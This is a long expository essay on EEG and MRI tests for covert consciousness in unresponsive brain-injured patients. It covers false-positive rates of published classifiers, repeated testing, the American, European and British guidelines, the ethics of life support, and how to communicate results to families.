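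With the corrected calculation fixed in advance, the false-call rate fell to 0.8% in the new patients and 2.4% in patients who had had a cardiac arrest. The test still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining movements and resting, down from 98% before the correction. But when other stroke patients imagined moving either the left or the right hand, the test could tell which hand in only 4% of them. The test may therefore detect that a patient is doing a task without showing that the patient is imagining the movement.

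The mistake may also affect the 25% figure. Bodien and colleagues cite the 2011 test among the EEG methods that their centres had tried on healthy volunteers, so some of their positive results may depend on that test. Gorenshtein and colleagues could not check because they did not have the recordings from Bodien's patients.

The du Bois rule fails for a different reason. The program tries many combinations of electrodes, frequency bands and other settings, and keeps whichever gives the highest accuracy at any moment of the task. A patient passes if this peak is above 70%, or if it is significantly higher than the peak in the second before the cue. But the task period lasts more than six seconds, so even in pure noise its peak will usually be higher than the peak in the one second before the cue. The rule gave a positive result in 38% of artificial recordings that contained only noise.

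In the original study, by Du Bois and colleagues, 31 of 42 patients (74%) passed, including 8 of the 14 in a vegetative state. How much this means depends on whether the cross-validation kept each block of trials together, which the article doesn't say. Gorenshtein and colleagues' version of the analysis had a false-call rate of 22%, while another reconstruction from the same text passed 96% of the recordings without commands, mostly because the two handled blocks differently. The original study also used a permutation test, and when Gorenshtein and colleagues required patients to pass that as well, their false-call rate dropped to 2%. Du Bois and colleagues knew that blocks can inflate accuracy and left the assessment runs out of one later comparison for this reason, but they had used those runs to decide who could go on to training.

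Guger's threshold is too easy to reach. The program makes ten guesses about which of eight places the patient is concentrating on, and the patient passes if more than 23% are right, which means at least three. The chance of passing by luck is about 12%, close to what Gorenshtein and colleagues found.

Gorenshtein and colleagues acknowledge that these figures have limits. The figures describe rebuilt analyses, and the original laboratories may have cleaned their data better or made other choices. The two versions of Guger's test gave false-call rates of 17% and 8% on the same recordings. Depending on the version, between one and four of the ten analyses had false-call rates significantly above 5%.

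A false-call rate is also not the same as a clinical false-positive rate, because nobody spoke to the patients in these recordings. During a clinical test, a patient hears the command and may react to its sound without following it. Claassen's classifier could still be picking up the difference between "keep" and "stop", and this check would not reveal it.

### Repeated recordings and stricter rules

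Doctors have good reason to test a patient more than once because awareness fluctuates, but each extra run is another chance to pass by luck. Guger's published rule accepts a pass on either of two runs, which raised its false-call rate to 24.5%. Among 639 patients with enough EEG for seven runs, 14% passed on the first run and 63% passed at least once in seven. Making the threshold stricter as the number of runs goes up corrects for this, but it also makes real responses harder to detect.

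Claassen's group did correct for repeated recordings, but they wrote in the supplement to their 2019 study that about five of the 16 positive patients were probably statistical flukes. Birch points out that this doesn't follow. Five is roughly 5% of the 104 patients, which is the number of false positives to expect if none of them were responding. If some were, the expected number is lower, because fewer patients could produce a false positive.

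Birch also thinks that the correction was too weak. It limits the expected share of positive results that are false, and Birch argues that a patient tested 100 times would still be very likely to get at least one false positive. This is mistaken for a patient who never responds. Every positive result from that patient is false, so keeping the expected false share at 5% means keeping the chance of any positive result at 5%. Birch's warning does apply to a patient who responds on some days, but a false positive on another day would still correctly identify the patient as someone who can respond.

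The choice of threshold affects detection rates across the literature. Gorenshtein, Leibovitch and Young (2026), in *Detection of Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, combined 94 studies with 2,652 patients and found that active tests were positive in about 32%. Studies with stricter rules found fewer positive patients, and those with more EEG sessions per patient found more. Stricter rules exclude more chance positives but also miss more weak, real responses, so the comparison cannot show which rate is closer to the truth. A detection rate therefore means little unless the study also reports its rule. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues recommend that reports of a positive EEG result state how often the same rule gives a positive result without commands, how many attempts it allows, and how many known responders it detects.

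### What the error rates would mean for patients

The following calculation is an illustration, because nobody knows the true rates. Suppose that 15% of unresponsive patients test positive, as in Claassen's studies, and that the test detects 38% of aware patients, as it did among Bodien's patients who followed commands. Suppose also that 5% of unaware patients test positive. If *p* is the share of patients who are aware, then

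0.15 = 0.38*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 0.30. Out of 1,000 patients, 303 are aware and 115 of them test positive. Another 697 are unaware, and 35 of them test positive. So 35 of the 150 positive results are false (23%), and 188 of the 850 patients with negative results are aware (22%).

| False-positive rate | Patients who are aware | Positive results that are false | Patients with negative results who are aware |
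|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 9% | 26% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | 22% |
| 10% | 18% | 55% | 13% |

Whether most positive results are right or wrong therefore depends on a few percentage points in the false-positive rate. At a rate of 15%, chance would account for every positive result.

Better detection would not reduce the share of positive results that are false. If the test found 76% of aware patients instead of 38%, only 4% of those with negative results would be aware, and families could take a negative result seriously. But with a 5% false-positive rate, 29% of positive results would still be false. That is slightly more than before because, if 15% of patients still tested positive, the higher detection rate would imply that fewer patients are aware.

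The example also gives an estimate of how closely MRI and EEG should agree. Two tests with a 38% detection rate, a 5% false-positive rate and unrelated errors should have a kappa of about 0.18. Bodien and colleagues found 0.04 at most. Either the two methods detect different patients, or more of the positive results are false than the example assumes. But only 122 patients had both tests, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

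The figures also depend on the cause of the injury. In Bodien's study, 45 of the patients who did not follow commands had lost oxygen to the brain, mostly through cardiac arrest, and only 4 of them tested positive. With a 38% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate, about half of the positive results in this group would be false.

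## What should a result change in a patient's care?

Doctors have to make decisions about an unresponsive patient with or without a test for covert consciousness, and the test may be wrong. How much weight a result deserves depends on the decision. Giving pain relief to someone who feels nothing usually does little harm. A mistake about life support can end the life of someone who would have recovered, or prolong a life the patient would not have wanted.

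### Three guidelines, three positions

The American guideline, *Practice guideline update recommendations summary* (Giacino, Katz and colleagues, 2018), grades its recommendations from "must" through "should" to "may". Its recommendation on brain tests for awareness is in the weakest category. Clinicians "may" use functional imaging or EEG when repeated bedside examinations leave the diagnosis unclear, or when something such as severe muscle stiffness makes the examination unreliable. The panel found too little evidence to support or reject routine use, and expected that widespread testing would not change most vegetative diagnoses.

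Even a positive result changes little under this guideline. The team may examine the patient more often and may postpone a planned cut in rehabilitation for as long as the doctor and the patient's representative agree. Nearly all the recommendations apply only from 28 days after the injury, so they do not cover the intensive-care patients whom Claassen tests. The exception, which is one of the few recommendations that use "must", is that clinicians talking to families during the first 28 days must not suggest that these patients all have a poor prognosis.

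Kondziella, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *European Academy of Neurology guideline on the diagnosis of coma*, are more favourable to testing. They suggest that doctors consider active functional MRI and high-density EEG for any patient who does not follow commands at the bedside, though they grade this as a weak recommendation. When methods disagree, they tell doctors to diagnose the highest level of consciousness shown by the bedside examination, EEG or imaging. One positive EEG therefore outweighs a negative scan and any number of negative bedside examinations.

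This rule makes sense if the tests miss many aware patients but rarely give false positives. Kondziella and colleagues think this is true, although they concede that nobody can estimate the error rates precisely. They argue that doctors should regard a patient who follows commands only in the scanner as conscious, and should not call the result a false positive. That is reasonable if the patient really followed the commands, but not if the result occurred by chance. Each additional test makes the rule more likely to label an unaware patient as aware. Three independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would together label 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of unaware patients as aware.

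In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians (2020) restricts these tests to registered research programmes. Its guideline group noted that many patients have metal implants or cannot lie flat for an hour, and that about one in five healthy volunteers fail to produce the imagery signal. The group was also unsure whether the tests add anything to detailed bedside assessment over time. Owen and two co-authors attacked this position in the journal *Brain* in 2021. Wade, Turner-Stokes and colleagues (2022), including John Pickard, a co-author of Owen's original tennis study, defended the guideline and complained that the critics had focused on one of its 73 recommendations.

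Good evidence supports the British emphasis on repeated examination. Kondziella and colleagues cite a study of 123 patients in which a single CRS-R assessment gave the wrong diagnosis in 36%, compared with 5% after five assessments. Any hospital with trained staff can do five assessments in ten days. But the study can't show how many patients were aware and showed no sign of it in any assessment.

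### Who can get a test

Recent authors disagree about whether testing is now standard. Hawkins writes that many professional societies recommend it routinely, and cites the European guideline and a 2024 journal article. In November 2026, Gorenshtein and colleagues described the European and American recommendations as weak. The guidelines' wording supports the second view, because "consider" and "may" leave a hospital free not to test.

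Even so, the European rule arguably demands more. *Ethical Implications of Neuroimaging That Detects Covert Consciousness*, Massachusetts General Hospital's summary of work by Young, Edlow and colleagues, points out that if the diagnosis must reflect the best result from any method, an assessment without MRI or EEG is incomplete. By that standard, nearly every assessment in the world is incomplete. McDonough reports that outside a few specialised centres such as Massachusetts General, most patients have no access to the tests or to experts who can interpret them. The hospital offers remote second opinions, and Edlow and Young hope that community hospitals will eventually make the recordings and send them there for analysis.

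Intensive-care teams elsewhere can still improve the bedside examination. *Updates in Management of Acute Disorders of Consciousness After Traumatic Injury* (Hudson, Seagreaves and Maiga, 2026) recommends a short version of the CRS-R designed for intensive care and warns against settling on a prognosis early.

### Fins and the right to be noticed

Joseph Fins's book *Rights Come to Mind* (2015) describes what happens after doctors save a patient's life. Fins interviewed more than 50 families, and the book follows Maggie Worthen, a college student who was diagnosed as vegetative after a stroke and later turned out to be minimally conscious. In Fins's account, doctors often make a diagnosis early and nobody revisits it. The patient goes to a nursing home, where staff feed, wash and turn patients but do not look for returning awareness. If a patient regains some consciousness there, it may go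 unnoticed for years.

Fins calls this a civil-rights wrong, because society is segregating conscious people for a disability and leaving them no way to be heard. Fins and the legal scholar Megan Wright later connected the argument to the Americans with Disabilities Act and to *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that needlessly confining disabled people to institutions is discrimination. On this view, patients are owed regular reassessment, rehabilitation, pain relief and help to communicate, and communication matters most because it lets a person rejoin family and community.

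Fins traces the neglect partly to the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, whose parents wanted to take her off a ventilator. As Hawkins recounts, the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed this in 1976 after the neurologist Fred Plum testified that she had lost her "cognitive sapient" state. The case helped establish a right to refuse life support, but Fins argues that doctors then came to see all disorders of consciousness as hopeless. Fins wants patients to have a right to care as well as the right to die.

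According to NeurologyLive, Fins and the neurologist James Bernat welcomed the American guideline as an "aspirational standard of care" that exposed the failings of current practice.

Much of this argument doesn't depend on EEG classifiers, because the misdiagnosed patients Fins describes are like those Schnakers and colleagues found with the CRS-R alone. The following table separates what every unresponsive patient should receive from what a positive test adds. It draws on the American guideline and on Hawkins, but the division is an interpretation.

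| Kind of care | For every unresponsive patient | After a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Repeat the CRS-R or a similar scale | Examine more often |
| Pain | Look for pain and treat it when there is reason to suspect it | Suspect pain more readily, even without a grimace |
| Company | Talk to the patient and explain what staff are doing | The same |
| Rehabilitation | Refer to a specialist team once medically stable | Delay any reduction |
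| Communication | Look for a usable signal, such as an eye movement | Also try imagery or a brain-computer interface |
| Prognosis | Avoid blanket pessimism in the first 28 days | Raise the estimate of recovery if the injury is recent |

Opinion on pain relief has changed considerably since 1994, when an American task force described vegetative patients as "unaware and insensate". Giacino and colleagues now tell clinicians to treat suspected pain whatever the patient's level of consciousness. Hawkins argues that doctors should strongly consider preventive pain relief for all these patients, because a negative test cannot exclude awareness. But some painkillers cause drowsiness, which can slow rehabilitation and could make an aware patient fail the next active test. Watching patients for signs of pain is not enough either. The usual pain scale depends heavily on movement, as Kondziella and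 colleagues warn, so it is least useful for a patient who is aware but cannot move.

Rehabilitation is harder to give to everyone because places are scarce. McDonough reports that unresponsive patients usually fail to meet the admission criteria and end up in long-term care. A hospital can fairly treat a positive test result as a reason to admit a patient. A negative result is a poor reason to refuse one, because most of the patients in Bodien's study who were known to follow commands failed the test. Requiring a positive result for admission would therefore exclude most of the people the test was supposed to help.

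### The harm in each error

In *Risk, diagnostic error, and the clinical science of consciousness*, Peterson, Owen and colleagues (2015) argue that choosing a statistical method for an active test is partly a moral choice. Researchers have no independent way to find out which method is more accurate, so they have to consider which mistake would do more harm.

After a false positive, a family may continue treatment that the patient would have refused, and may spend months hoping to reach someone who is not conscious. The patient may also occupy an intensive-care bed that someone else needs. After a false negative, a team may give up on rehabilitation or withdraw life support from a person who is aware.

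A simple calculation shows why one threshold cannot suit every decision. Let *p* be the probability that the patient is aware. Suppose that treating an unaware patient as aware does harm *A*, and treating an aware patient as unaware does harm *B*. The expected harms are (1 − *p*)*A* and *pB*, so it is better to treat the patient as aware whenever

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If untreated pain is 19 times as bad as unnecessary medication, doctors should give pain relief whenever the probability of awareness is above 5%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the probability has to be above 50%. Under the 5% threshold, a patient with a 22% chance of being aware, as in the earlier example of a negative result, should get pain relief. The same 22% might not justify an expensive or risky treatment aimed only at conscious patients. Doctors need the probability for both decisions, and they can't get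 it from a laboratory that reports only "positive" or "negative".

### How withdrawing treatment can confirm a prognosis

Giacino and colleagues cite a study of severe traumatic brain injury in which 32% of patients died in hospital, and 70% of those deaths followed the withdrawal of life support. The decision to withdraw it was more closely associated with the hospital than with the patient's age, pupil reactions or initial coma score, so similar patients apparently lived or died depending on which hospital treated them. McDonough notes that withdrawal often happens within three days.

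Withdrawing treatment early can make a poor prognosis come true. A doctor predicts that a patient will not recover, the family agrees to stop treatment, and the patient dies. The death seems to confirm the prediction, although nobody knows what would have happened with more time. If researchers include such deaths in their data, the sign that prompted the prediction will seem more reliable than it is, and doctors will trust it more.

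CMD testing could produce the same effect. In Egbebike's study, 17 of the 166 patients without CMD (10%) recovered. If another hospital withdrew life support from half of 166 similar patients because of their negative results, only eight or nine would probably recover, or about 5%. The recovery rate after a negative result would be half as high, so the test would seem better at predicting bad outcomes even though it had not changed. Researchers can reduce this bias by withholding results from the treating doctors, but then a family may decide about life support without evidence they would have wanted.

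Waiting gives some patients time to improve. Giacino and colleagues mention 17 people who still could not follow commands a year after a traumatic injury, eight of whom regained the ability within the next four years. This was a small group that had been admitted to rehabilitation, so the proportion among all patients is probably lower. Waiting also makes it harder to withdraw treatment. A patient who depends on a ventilator in the first week may be breathing unaided after a month. Stopping life support then means stopping the food and water given through a tube, which many families find much harder to accept.

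### Is awareness a reason to prolong life?

Kahane and Savulescu (2009), in *Brain Damage and the Moral Significance of Consciousness*, argue that a positive test may weaken the case for keeping a patient alive. Unlike a permanently unconscious patient, a conscious one can be in pain, lonely or frightened, with no way to say so, though they can also enjoy a familiar voice. If the bad experiences outweigh the good, prolonging life harms the patient. The case against prolonging life may be even stronger if much of the patient's intellect survives, because the patient can then understand their situation.

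The Royal College of Physicians similarly warns that, for many patients, greater awareness can mean being worse off. English courts have moved in the same direction. They used to ask whether a patient was permanently vegetative before allowing doctors to withdraw tube feeding. Since *Aintree v James* (2013) and *Briggs v Briggs* (2016), the central question has been whether the patient could regain a quality of life that they personally would value, which a positive test can help to assess but cannot settle.

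Healthy people may also be too pessimistic about such a life. In a 2011 survey by Bruno and colleagues of people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, 47 of 65 described themselves as happy. This is a reason not to assume that an aware, immobile patient must be miserable. But the people surveyed could communicate, and the unhappiest may have been less willing to take part. Kahane and Savulescu are right that awareness can count either way. Usually nobody can find out which way it counts for an individual patient with CMD, so the decision has to rest mainly on what the patient said and valued before the injury.

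A positive test can also make an earlier refusal of treatment harder to interpret. Some people sign a document refusing life support if they become permanently unconscious. A positive test may mean that this condition has not been met, even though the patient might have feared being conscious and unable to move even more than being unconscious. The family then has to consider why the patient signed the document.

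The philosopher Matthew Braddock proposes treating these patients as persons whatever their diagnosis. Hawkins agrees, explaining that denying personhood to a conscious patient is worse than granting it to an unconscious one. This is persuasive for everyday care, because speaking to a patient, protecting their privacy and treating their pain do little harm if the presumption is wrong. Hawkins adds that the presumption may help recovery, since some studies have found stronger brain activity, and sometimes better recovery, in patients who heard loved ones' voices or stories from their own lives. But those findings support providing the voices and stories, which staff can do without taking a view on whether the patient is conscious.

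Presuming that a patient is aware doesn't settle whether to continue life support. Conscious people are entitled to refuse treatment, and anyone who presumes awareness must also take seriously that the patient may be suffering. Hawkins worries about existential distress as well as physical pain, because these patients cannot distract themselves or act on what they want.

### When a patient can answer yes or no

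The best way to learn what patients want would be to ask them, as Monti's team did with one man in the scanner, but the method has rarely worked since. Even a reliable yes-or-no signal would not be enough for informed consent. To consent to an operation or refuse life support, a person has to understand the options, remember them long enough to compare them, and express a choice. A patient who answers "yes" to "Do you want to go on living?" may have misunderstood the question, may be thinking only of that day, or may want to add a condition. The patient also cannot ask about alternatives or raise a subject the questioner has overlooked.

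Reading errors make this worse. The Royal College of Physicians accepts yes-or-no answers as functional communication if the patient gets six out of six simple questions right on two consecutive occasions. Guessing would achieve that once in 4,096 attempts. But if a brain-computer interface read each answer correctly 80% of the time, a patient who knew all 12 answers would pass only 7% of the time (0.8¹²). Examiners who keep the standard will exclude people who understand perfectly well, but relaxing it risks acting on answers that the patient never gave.

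Hawkins expects that only a small subset of patients will ever be able to give informed consent in this way, because patients tire quickly and their attention fluctuates. Simpler questions can still be worth asking. If a patient repeatedly answers that something hurts, a nurse can look for the cause without first being certain of the answer. The same goes for asking whether the patient wants music or a visitor. For people who are regaining some ability to choose, Fins has proposed "mosaic" decision-making, in which family and clinicians combine whatever the patient can now express with what they know of the patient's earlier values. This seems a sensible use of an unreliable signal, provided that the family does not mistake its own interpretation for what the patient expressed.

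### What to tell the family

Until a patient can communicate reliably, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for the patient. The surrogate follows the patient's known wishes or, if there are none, works out what the patient would have chosen. Hawkins cites a survey in which surrogates thought CMD results would help them, but says that doctors have little professional guidance on how to explain the results. The thought that the patient can hear them comforts some relatives and horrifies others.

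Before the test, doctors should tell families what the result could change. If a family would continue treatment for three more months either way, a negative result should not shorten that time. Doctors should also explain that the test cannot show whether the patient is in pain. They should say that patients with CMD recover more often than others, but that 59% of the CMD patients in Egbebike's study did not recover within a year. The Royal College of Physicians advises doctors to say exactly what they expect to improve and to avoid the word "recovery", because families may hear it as a return to normal.

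Doctors also need a way to express uncertainty. Birch thinks that quoting a test's error rate to relatives would confuse them, and proposes giving them a probability for the individual patient in standard phrases such as "likely" or "unlikely". The doctor would start with an estimate based on the patient's history and adjust it according to the strength of the test result. With the 38% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate assumed earlier, the adjustment would look like this:

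| Chance of awareness before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 22% |
| 10% | 46% | 7% |

The same positive result makes awareness likely in one patient but leaves it slightly less likely than not in another. Birch's proposal is hard to apply because it needs a starting estimate, and researchers do not know how common covert consciousness is in any group of patients. Two honest doctors could start with estimates of 10% and 30% and give the same family different answers. But the figures in the negative column are a reason for both doctors not to tell relatives that the patient is certainly unaware. David Fischer, a neurologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told McDonough that when families ask whether the patient knows they are there, he tells them he doesn't know.
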